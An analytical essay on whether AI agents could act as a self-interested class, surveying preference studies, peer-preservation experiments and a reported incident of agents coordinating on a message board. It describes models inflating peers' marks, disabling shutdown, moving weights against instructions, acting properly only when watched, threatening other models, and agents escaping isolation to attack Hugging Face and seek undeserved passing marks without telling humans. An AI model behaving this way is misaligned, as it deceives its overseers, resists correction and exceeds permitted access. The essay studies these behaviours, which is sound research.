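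"Utility Engineering" found some preferences in AI models that would suit a group gaining power. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. But they were also more averse to outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, which counts against the expectation that AIs will seize it.

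Similar utilities don't show that AI models have a common interest, because the measure can't distinguish allies from rivals. If two models both prefer "You receive $500,000" to a 10% fall in global poverty, they count as similar, though each would want the money for itself. If both prefer the fall in poverty, they are allies, but most aid workers would side with them. The list contains outcomes of both kinds. Some of the choices may also imitate human preferences, since a model probably has no use for a kayak.

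Other studies also find that models resemble one another, mostly on questions unrelated to AI. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average, with only a small difference between pairs from the same developer (76.84%) and pairs from different developers (72.2%). *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used scenarios that divided the models sharply. Models from the same company generally prioritized similar values, though they differed on some. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favoured exploration and growth most often and benevolence and connection least often in everyday dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. People with opposite views on shutting down AI agents could share these priorities.

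Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as consistent as Mazeika and colleagues claim. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, they built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. A model passes a comparison between a ladder and a fixed outcome if it never chooses the ladder outcome less often as that outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

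The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got the top score, possibly because it had drafted the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes about the legal rights of AIs, because a right that AIs either have or lack can't be graded in steps. We can therefore learn little from their results about how consistent models are on the issue that would matter most to a rising group of AI agents.

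Choices between short statements may also be a poor guide to how a model acts. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their choices revealed. Mazeika and colleagues tested this partly with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a study of 106 models, found a "crystallized value core" in the advanced ones, but a model's answers still swung when researchers repeated a question. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, uses a case study to show how narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of the cultural values that models express.

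The most useful check for agents is whether their preferences stay the same when the task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) reran part of the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked each question plainly and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is an identical order, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks. Exchange rates, such as how much money a model values as much as one life, were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

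Trhlik and colleagues count self-preservation among the subjects on which models' preferences are least stable between tasks. In three of the five models, though, the self-preservation outcomes stayed in the same order relative to one another. Mistral Small 4 was the clearest exception. The positions of these outcomes among all 50 shifted more widely, by 2.7 places on average. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether the task changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read.

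Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings varied considerably with the task. The list included preventing one human death in each of seven world regions. The model ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above six of these seven outcomes when the question was part of a school essay, above two when it was part of a video script, and above none in the other three tasks. If these rankings guided what agents did, copies of the model helping with homework could disagree with copies drafting the news about whether protecting an AI's values matters more than preventing a human death.

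## Whether AI agents side with one another

People can share an interest for generations without acting on it. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that industry had already made workers a class in relation to their employers, but not yet a class "for itself". In his account, they became one as they united during disputes and began to defend their common interests.

Marx's best-known example of a class that never became a political group is the French peasants with small plots, whom he described in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). They were then the largest class in France. Their lives and debts were much alike, but each family grew most of what it ate and had little to do with families elsewhere. Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack, which lie side by side without any connection. After men gained the vote in 1848, the peasants had numbers, formal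 political power and a common class position. But they had no national organisation, and Marx argued that they therefore looked for a master to represent them. They found one in Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the president who overthrew the republic in December 1851.

An airline's 5,000 rebooking agents are more isolated than peasants were, since none of them sees what the others are doing and each runs for less than an hour. Peasants had to meet to discover how alike they were. But if training had left a model with a tendency to favour other AIs, every copy would have it from the start, so AI agents could be loyal to one another without ever having been in contact.

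The political philosopher Iris Marion Young drew a similar distinction in *Gender as Seriality* (1994). She wanted to speak of women as a collective without claiming that all women share an identity or goals, so she borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a *series*. A series is a number of people whom some object or practice puts in the same position, though they have no common project. Sartre's example is a line of people waiting for a bus. If the bus doesn't come, they may start to talk, complain and share a taxi. They are then a *group*, because they recognise one another as being in the same situation and act on it together. After the ride, they may become a series again.

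Agents that depend on the same servers and are subject to the same shutdown rules are a series, whatever their attitude to one another. For the premise of loyalty to hold, an agent must also side with other agents because they are AI agents, even when its principal wants something else.

### Overworked agents

Imas, Hall and Nguyen looked for something like class consciousness by giving agents tedious work. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), they told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

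- *The work.* For half the agents, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. For the other half, it rejected adequate summaries five or six times, saying only that they still didn't fully meet the rubric.
- *The pay.* After the task, some agents learned that all four workers had earned the same. Others learned that pay had depended on performance or on a coin flip, or that a human-operated system had received more.
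- *The manager.* Half the agents had a respectful manager and half had a curt one.
- *The stakes.* Half the agents heard nothing about consequences. The other half heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Each agent then rated, from 1 to 7, how much it agreed with statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, merit and companies' obligations to AI. Agents that had repeatedly redone their work expressed less faith in the system. Their answers changed most on whether society needs radical restructuring.

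The agents' answers shifted by only about 2% to 5% of the scale, at most about a third of a point. The largest shift, in Sonnet, was still about 0.6 standard deviations, because a model's answers vary little from session to session. If they typically vary by half a point, a shift of 0.3 points is 0.6 standard deviations, though few people would see much difference between a 3.5 and a 3.2 on a questionnaire. Sonnet was also the only model that became noticeably more favourable to redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI models. When Imas and colleagues asked the agents for tweets and opinion pieces, the words that most distinguished the overworked agents' writing were "unionize" and "hierarchy".

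Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference, which a theory of class would not predict. If AI workers thought of themselves as "us", news that a human-operated system had received more should have mattered a good deal. Wright's theory also predicts that who gets the proceeds matters at least as much as how dull the work is. A Marxist could reply that overwork and arbitrary discipline cause class conflict too, and Marx wrote a long chapter on the working day. But the treatments also differed in strength. An agent whose work the manager rejects six times has a record full of rejections, while the news about pay comes once, after the work is over. The experiment therefore can't show that agents respond to drudgery but are indifferent to money.

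A new session normally starts with no memory of the last one. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write a short note for a future instance working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Those whose predecessors had done the tedious version expressed more radical views on average.

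Leaving these notes looks a little like older workers telling younger ones what the bosses are like. However, one note, by Gemini 3 Pro, warned the next worker about arbitrary rules and recommended looking for some way to be heard. If there was none, the next worker should "simply execute the task as given". This is advice on putting up with a bad job, with no suggestion of joining other agents to change it.

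Most of the survey was about human society, and an agent that supports unions agrees with millions of people. Only the statements about companies' obligations to AI were about AIs themselves, and only Sonnet's answers to those changed noticeably. The experiment also measured agents' opinions but not their conduct. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that his team still wanted to find out whether the attitudes affect what agents do.

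Hall also suggested that the opinions come from the many complaints about work on Reddit that models have learned from. In his account, a thankless task leads a model to adopt the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist, objects more strongly in The Wire. He says that the agents are reproducing patterns in human writing, not developing class consciousness, since training on management literature could equally produce agents that praise productivity.

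Maitra is probably right about the source of the opinions, but that isn't reason enough to dismiss them. English workers also learned to talk about class from newspapers and speakers. We take a Chartist's opinions seriously because he held on to them among different people and took risks for them. An overworked agent's opinions last only until the session ends, unless someone gives its note to the next agent, and nobody has asked it to take any risk for them.

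### Agents in contact with one another

Marx thought that peasants failed to become a class for themselves partly because they had so little contact with one another. AI agents have plenty of contact on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026, where only agents are meant to post and people watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents there and found many of the statistical patterns seen on human sites.

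*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some of the outward signs of a group. Agents adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others, even agents from other communities, broke them. But they tended to stop replying rather than continue a dispute. Their behaviour matched the characters they declared only weakly, and the match got weaker the more they interacted.

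*Form Without Function* (2026) describes even thinner relations. Agents hardly ever argued, and they almost never returned one another's attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of human life online or agents have social relations of a kind that we don't easily recognise. The second possibility is hard to rule out, but a theory of political groups needs relations that we can identify.

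Some of what looks like the agents' own politics may also come from people, and posts written by people aren't evidence of the agents' aims. "Collective Behavior of AI Agents" mentions continuing debates about whether the accounts really belong to agents and how much people take part. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a February 2026 *New York Post* article reporting that claims on the site about an AI takeover in 2047 appeared to be trolling by humans.

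People also steer the agents openly, through the instructions they give them. *Form Without Function* reports that new firm rules changed overnight how much the agents posted, commented, voted and spammed, while the agents largely ignored guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, presumably because these came from the underlying models. If someone can change what 100,000 agents do by editing their instructions, the agents are more like Sartre's bus queue than like the people who share a taxi.

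Moltbook is a weak test of loyalty, though, because agents that post there seldom have to choose between one another and their principals. Agents that say little to each other on a discussion site might still protect each other when something is at stake.

### A taste for text written by AI

An agent could favour other AIs without any sense of belonging with them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues adapted a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. They asked a model to choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, without telling it who had written which. GPT-4 chose descriptions by GPT-4 nearly 90% of the time, while human research assistants chose them 28% of the time.

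The models may sometimes have been right to prefer model-written text. Research assistants choosing between abstracts of scientific papers also preferred GPT-4's, 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore find a bias against humans only in the choices between products. They think the most likely cause is a halo effect, in which a model rates something more highly because its description reads like a model's writing.

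They published a larger version in 2025, in which five models wrote descriptions and the same five judged them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reconstructed the results to find out whether models prefer AI writing in general or their own in particular. His "own-model premium" is the average share of choices that a model's text wins when that model judges, minus the average share it wins when another model judges. For products, the shares were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 percentage points.

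To test whether the premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin shuffled the labels that match judges to writers. Of the 120 ways to arrange the five judges, 29 gave a premium at least as large, so the data provide no good evidence of favouritism. Across products, papers and film summaries together, the premium was 1.9 points, also indistinguishable from zero. The study would almost certainly have detected a five-point premium but could easily have missed a two-point one. By contrast, each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

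If AI models had the clan loyalty that Hanson expects of his ems, each model would strongly prefer its own text to other models' text. The preference that models share for AI-written text is closer to what a class of all AI agents would need, but it benefits sellers rather than AI agents. Both descriptions in each pair advertise the same product, so the seller who had a model write the advertisement benefits. Laurito and colleagues worry that paying for such help could become a kind of tax on doing business, which would hurt people who can't afford it. AI agents would gain at humans' expense only if they traded for themselves and people lacked access to the best models.

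Models also favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that when models included AI in their advice on investments, studies, careers and startups, they usually put it at the top of the list. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models predicted a salary about 10% higher. This bias benefits people who work in AI and the companies that employ them, but not AI agents.

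### Agents that protect other agents

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tests an agent's loyalty by putting its instructions in conflict with another AI's survival. This is a harder test than a preference for a kind of prose or the choices between short statements in preference studies, where the agent gives up nothing.

The scenarios take place at a fictional company. One agent, the critic, has to assess a second agent's work or manage files that include the second agent's weights. If the critic does the job properly, the second agent will be shut down. Nobody tells the critic to prevent the shutdown. From company documents or its own stored memory, the critic learns how well the two have worked together. The second agent has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if it has been cooperative, 5.2 if it has been middling and 2.1 if it has been uncooperative.

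All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected a peer model. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two models each from Google and Anthropic, and one each from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Acting as critics, the models gave a peer better marks than it deserved, interfered with its shutdown, or moved its weights to safety against instructions. Some behaved properly only when they believed people were watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the most extreme results, and rates varied widely between models and scenarios.

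Peers with low trust scores also got some protection, though less than friendly ones. This is evidence for loyalty, since people who feel they belong together often defend members they dislike, as a union does when it represents an unpopular worker. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would end a peer, called them "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

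Models were also more likely to protect themselves when a peer was present. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time with a peer present and 1% without. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a similar effect in two of the four models in a separate experiment. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. But in response to shutdown decisions, some models overrode the instructions, some refused on moral grounds and some fully complied, so not all AI models protect peers whenever they can.

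Some earlier cases in which models resisted their own shutdown had a simpler explanation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to conflicting instructions, which required the model both to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down. Kahn also mentions work by Google DeepMind in which scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer experiments, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Conflicting instructions explain the peer results less well, because a critic that inflates a peer's marks is failing at its only task, whereas a model that keeps running to finish its maths is following one of its instructions.

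*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the experiment with five of the models. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, and their results also differed from those they had published, possibly because Google had changed the model or how it served it.

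The replication also added the most relevant control, which kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as the AI. This is strong evidence against loyalty to AIs as such, unless the experiment missed a sizeable difference. It may have missed a moderate one, because with 50 runs per condition, two rates near 50% can differ by almost 20 percentage points by chance. The text reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, though a table in the appendix lists 100.

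Models sometimes threaten one another. In *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*, one model coordinated the work of others without any stated authority over them. The four models from developers other than Anthropic made existential threats against the models they coordinated in 89 of 120 conversations, while the two Anthropic models did so in 1 of 60. Agents that threaten other agents to get work done resemble foremen more than fellow workers. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, models also tended to favour themselves when the alternative was another AI.

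### Loyalty, role-play or caution

These results leave several plausible explanations for why agents protect peers. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a blog post in which the researchers mention "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and "something resembling AI solidarity". They also list role-playing and the reproduction of patterns in training data.

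One interpretation is that a critic protects its peer out of loyalty, because both are AIs. Loyalty would explain why peers benefit even when they are uncooperative, but not why human employees benefit as much, or why models threaten and displace other models elsewhere. A critic could be loyal to AIs and also kind to humans, just as a miner who would never cross a picket line might save a drowning manager. But then the experiments would be measuring kindness, and we would need other evidence of loyalty.

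On the role-play reading, the critic is continuing a story. Human writing is full of friends who break the rules to save each other, and of robots that resist being switched off. A document about how well two colleagues get on is an odd thing to find while marking maths answers, and a reader of novels would expect it to matter later. This reading explains why friendlier peers get more protection, why human colleagues get it too, and why a model in the role of a coordinator may threaten the agents under it. Role-play can still do damage, because an agent that moves a weight file while playing a part has really moved it. Politically, however, role-play differs from loyalty because whoever sets the scene can change the part the agent plays.

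The third reading is over-general caution. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and a model may count deleting an AI as harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals and its request for an appeal fit this well. Kahn suggests that the caution may come from the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's values, which commits the company to preserving the weights of models it retires but doesn't tell Claude to protect other AIs. Caution would also explain why models protect uncooperative peers, and human employees too if a model counts losing a job as a comparable harm. It doesn't explain as well why a friendly history makes so much difference, or why a cautious model would deceive its principal instead of objecting.

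The replication measured the tendency at three stages of training in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The total rate of misconduct barely changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%, although the model moved weights less often and feigned obedience more often. So the later stages of training didn't create the tendency. It could still come from caution, because the first measurement came after a stage that may already have taught the model to avoid harm. Among five sizes of another model, Qwen3.5, the smaller ones tended to protect peers more. If this held generally, it would be hard to see protection as solidarity that grows as AI becomes more capable.

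The models' reasoning doesn't settle whether they side with one another. In nearly all the cases of misconduct by Kimi K2.5 that the replication examined, the model noted that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. We would expect this from a loyal agent, but also from one writing a story about a loyal agent, or from one with a misplaced moral objection.

An experiment could separate the readings by changing one feature of the scenario at a time, because the three predict different results:

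| Change to the scenario | If loyalty | If role-play | If caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human employee replaces the AI peer | Protection falls | Little change if the story stays the same | Little change if the harm is comparable |
| The documents no longer mention any relationship | Protection mostly remains | Protection falls sharply | Protection mostly remains |
| The critic knows that the peer can be restored in full | Protection falls somewhat | Little change | Protection falls sharply |
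| Either the AI peer or a human employee must go | The critic favours the AI | The critic follows the cues in the story | The critic objects to both |

The last row matters most for the rising-group model, whose premise is about what agents do when interests clash. According to the replication, Potter and colleagues have since turned to a forced choice of this kind, between a peer and a human partner. To show that agents side with one another, a preference for the peer would have to hold even when the human has the better record and the friendlier history, because a critic that saves whichever colleague was nicer to it is not taking the AIs' side.

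Researchers should also vary which model the peer runs on, as Laurito and colleagues did with the models that wrote and judged text. With eight models in each role, they could calculate Żatuchin's premium for protection instead of prose. A large premium would point to loyalty among copies, which could divide agents into many small groups. If models protected all AI peers equally and humans much less, that would point to a class of AI agents.

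Finally, the scenarios would have to look like ordinary work. Potter and colleagues ran some of theirs in software that companies already use for agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently moved weights. But the company and its files were fictional, and Imas and colleagues saw clear signs in their own study that models noticed they were in an experiment. A better test might include the peer's shutdown among a hundred routine decisions about servers and licences, with nothing to mark it as special.

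## Whether AI agents can act together

Members of a group may share an interest and wish one another well, yet still not act on that interest. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). What a group wins usually goes to all its members, including those who did not help. When a union wins higher wages at a factory, for instance, workers who never paid dues often get the raise too. Each member therefore has a reason to free ride, and if most of them do, the group wins nothing.

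### Why a thousand members might do nothing

Suppose a group of 1,000 members wants a new law that would be worth 10 to each of them. Each member can contribute 1, which raises the chance of the law by 0.1 percentage points. If everybody contributes, the law is certain and each member is 9 better off.

A member who cares only about herself abstains, because contributing costs her 1 and raises her chance of getting 10 by only 0.001, which is worth 0.01. This is true however many others contribute. If 600 of them do, she can expect 6 by abstaining and 5.01 by contributing. The other 999 reason the same way, so the law fails, although every member would gladly have contributed in exchange for everyone else doing so.

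Small groups have less of this problem. With five members, each raising the chance by a fifth, a contribution is worth 2 to the contributor. Olson therefore expected a handful of large firms to organise more easily than millions of consumers. He thought large groups need *selective incentives*, which are benefits that only contributors get or penalties that only free riders face. Unions, for example, have offered their members insurance, and some have made membership a condition of the job. Olson also argued against Marx that if workers are as self-interested as Marx's capitalists, each will leave the revolution to the others.

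Selective incentives would be hard to offer to AI agents. A session that lasts fifteen minutes has no use for sickness insurance and couldn't be fined next week. But Olson's difficulty depends on members caring mainly about themselves. If a member counts everyone's gain as her own, her contribution is worth 0.001 × 10 × 1,000 = 10, ten times what she gives up, so she contributes even if nobody else does. If she counts each other member's gain at a tenth of her own, her contribution is worth 1.009, still slightly more than the 1 she gives up. Agents with a shared impersonal goal would also contribute, since none of them would mind which one bore the burden.

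### A thousand copies and one decision

Copies of one model might have a reason to contribute even if each cared only about itself. Suppose the 1,000 members are copies facing the same choice at the same moment, and one is confident that the others will choose as it does. It can then ignore the case where it abstains and 600 others contribute. Either all contribute and each ends up with 9, or none do and each ends up with nothing, so it contributes.

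The copies need not be perfectly alike. Suppose a copy thinks that 80% of the others will contribute if it does, and 60% if it doesn't. Contributing is then worth about 2 to it, still more than the cost. A gap of about ten percentage points is enough, so a fairly weak link between the copies' choices can make contributing worthwhile, just as a fairly weak concern for one another can.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) discusses two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis thought it rational to betray even a near-perfect replica of oneself. A prisoner's decision is evidence of what his replica has done but doesn't cause it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't cause it. On Lewis's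 view, each of the 1,000 copies still adds only 0.001 to the chance of the law by contributing, and a copy that contributes is confusing good news with good results.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in 1983, arguing that equally rational players should realise they will reach the same answer and should therefore cooperate. He tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all the others. The fourteen who betrayed earned $43 each and the six who cooperated earned $15 each, while universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57.

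Hofstadter's friends were different people, so each could reasonably doubt that the rest would think as he did. His argument is stronger for copies. If two copies run the same calculation on the same input, one can't contribute while the other abstains. A defender of Lewis can reply that this only means the copies have no real choice, and that a situation may reward people who reason badly. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters less in practice than it seems to, because agents at work seldom receive the same input. An airline's agent and a bank's agent have different instructions, and providers usually add some randomness to the choice of each word, so even the same question can get different answers. The argument also requires each copy to know that the others are copies, which it often has no way to find out.

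*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes an experiment in which two AI models played a game for 20 rounds. Each round, both models received 10 points and decided how much to put in a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player got back only 0.8 of each point it put in, so a selfish player would keep everything, but two players who always matched each other would get back 1.6 for every point each put in. Long and Teplica told the models half the time that they were playing "another AI agent" and half the time that they were playing themselves. The opponent was actually a different model, with GPT-4o playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick playing Qwen3.

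If models reasoned as Hofstadter recommends, selfish ones should have given more when they believed they faced themselves. When the instructions told both players to maximise their own payoffs, all four models did give roughly 2 to 3 points more, according to the results table, though one sentence in the text contradicts this. But when the instructions told both to put collective welfare first, all four gave less to a supposed copy, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. In these two conditions the differences shrank to less than 0.7 points and no longer all went the same way. Either the models don't reliably reason about copies, or a slight change of wording is enough to stop them from doing so.

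### Superorganisms and very large firms

Copies might also cooperate because someone has selected them for it. Shulman (2010) considers human brain emulations like Hanson's ems in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Emulations that accept being deleted would be more valuable to employers. People work much better on a good morning than at the end of a long day, so an employer could save an emulation at its best, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. An employer could also train a thousand copies in a thousand ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist, but those that thought of another copy as themselves, or cared more about the common project than about who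 completed it, would not. Shulman expects competition to push wages down to the cost of renting the hardware. At that point even a modest advantage would let superorganisms, groups of such copies, outbid everyone else for computers.

This is an evolutionary answer to Olson. Nobody has to persuade the 1,000 members to contribute, because the market has already removed the ones who wouldn't. Copies could also stay loyal, because each would agree to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state before its experiences changed its values. Shulman concludes that they could solve collective action problems without any law over them. In his example, one side in a war can destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. People who value their own lives would never attack, whereas a superorganism could attack and then restore its population from the saved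 copies once it had built new hardware.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He granted that shared values help people work together, but thought Shulman had exaggerated the benefit and ignored the drawbacks. Values are more uniform within one brain than across a family, and within a firm than across a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Hanson also argued that a group made of short-lived copies of one em would struggle to learn. If copies specialise as a lawyer, a plumber and a programmer, there may be no known way to merge them again, and the single em that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

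Hanson thought ems could get most of the same benefits through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer, much as a farmer accepts the risk of a bad harvest. Hanson also said that those who share values perfectly can still coordinate poorly.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies the argument to AGI instead of brain emulations. Large firms can spread their fixed costs, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large companies grow. Much of this cost arises because employees and the firm want different things. For example, a salesman promises a delivery date the factory can't meet, or a manager hides a failing project until after her bonus. Firms pay for supervisors and audits to catch such behavior. If the workers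 were all copies that wanted what their chief executive wanted, they could rely on each other to tell the truth. Dai expects such firms to become far larger than today's, and thinks the most efficient arrangement might be copies of one AGI running an entire economy.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that in his own experience of big companies, he had wanted what the company wanted, but its plans were too large and complicated to follow. Copies that share every value would still have to tell each other what they are doing. Dai answered that a firm could split into divisions that ran almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when it was worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai remained unsure because of Hanson's remark about perfectly shared values. He had asked which other factors Hanson had in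 mind and received no answer.

The later essay *What fully automated firms will look like* goes further, describing firms in which millions of AI copies pass on everything they learn without loss, so that from outside the firm looks like a single mind. If that became possible, Shah's problem would largely disappear.

Dai and Shulman disagree with Hanson about how much copies could achieve together, but not about who would benefit. The copies in Dai's firms cooperate because each is loyal to a person at the top. A million such copies would make their owner powerful, but they would act together as soldiers do. The rising-group model needs agents that organise without instructions from their principals, as some did in July 2026.

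### The message board of July 2026

OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, and intended to keep each agent isolated from the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents exchanged messages instead. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 records of individual agents and the messages they had exchanged.

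The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent posted a request for help with a task it couldn't solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, most of the agents then on the board turned to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

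The agents quickly divided up the work. The one that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time left. The newcomer wrote that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and issued hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents recruited volunteers for particular jobs.

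They also developed rules. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off changing it, or veto a proposal. One agent wanted to email an outside researcher to ask for data and put the idea to the board first. Another vetoed it because it would amount to manipulating a stranger, and the first obeyed. The veto was surprisingly scrupulous, given that the agents were helping with a break-in. The episode also shows that the first agent thought it needed the other agents' permission. Very few agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

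Some agents took risks for the others. Agents on the board needed information that one of them could get only by trying something that might ruin its attempt at its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time and asked them to try, sometimes insistently. One volunteer accepted a test that might permanently end its run, and it never reported back. In their reasoning, agents spoke of helping their "peers" or the "collective", and one called its action altruistic because it would have finished before the results came in. METR's investigators looked for free riding and did not notice any, though a small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks.

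The sacrifices were smaller than they sound, however, because many volunteers believed that their attempts were already spoiled. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the example of the 1,000 members, this agent is like a member who loses almost nothing by contributing, instead of 1, so contributing can make sense even for a self-regarding member. Agents with more to lose were more hesitant. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but called it off minutes before finishing because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another promised to volunteer, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in after an agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others.

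Most agents also expected the attack to help them. METR had AI agents sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how OpenAI would mark their work | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or access | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
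| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help peers or return a favour | 21 |

Solidarity comes last in this list, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Olson's collective action problem arises when members gain little from their own effort. These agents hoped to gain directly from theirs, and they needed only a short message to tell the others what they found.

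The cooperation often broke down as well. One agent found that someone had changed a shared file it had asked everyone to leave alone, and it blamed someone reckless or malicious. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted in another's name and set off something neither wanted. After that, at least 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents often duplicated each other's work, and in the period METR studied they never achieved their main aim of getting a passing mark on tasks they couldn't honestly pass.

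These failures support Hanson's remark about shared values. Nearly all the agents were copies, wanted the same result and said they wanted to help each other, yet they still got in each other's way. Being alike did help in one way Hanson doesn't mention, which is that agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense. The investigators attribute this to the agents being instances of the same or similar models with the same or similar tasks.

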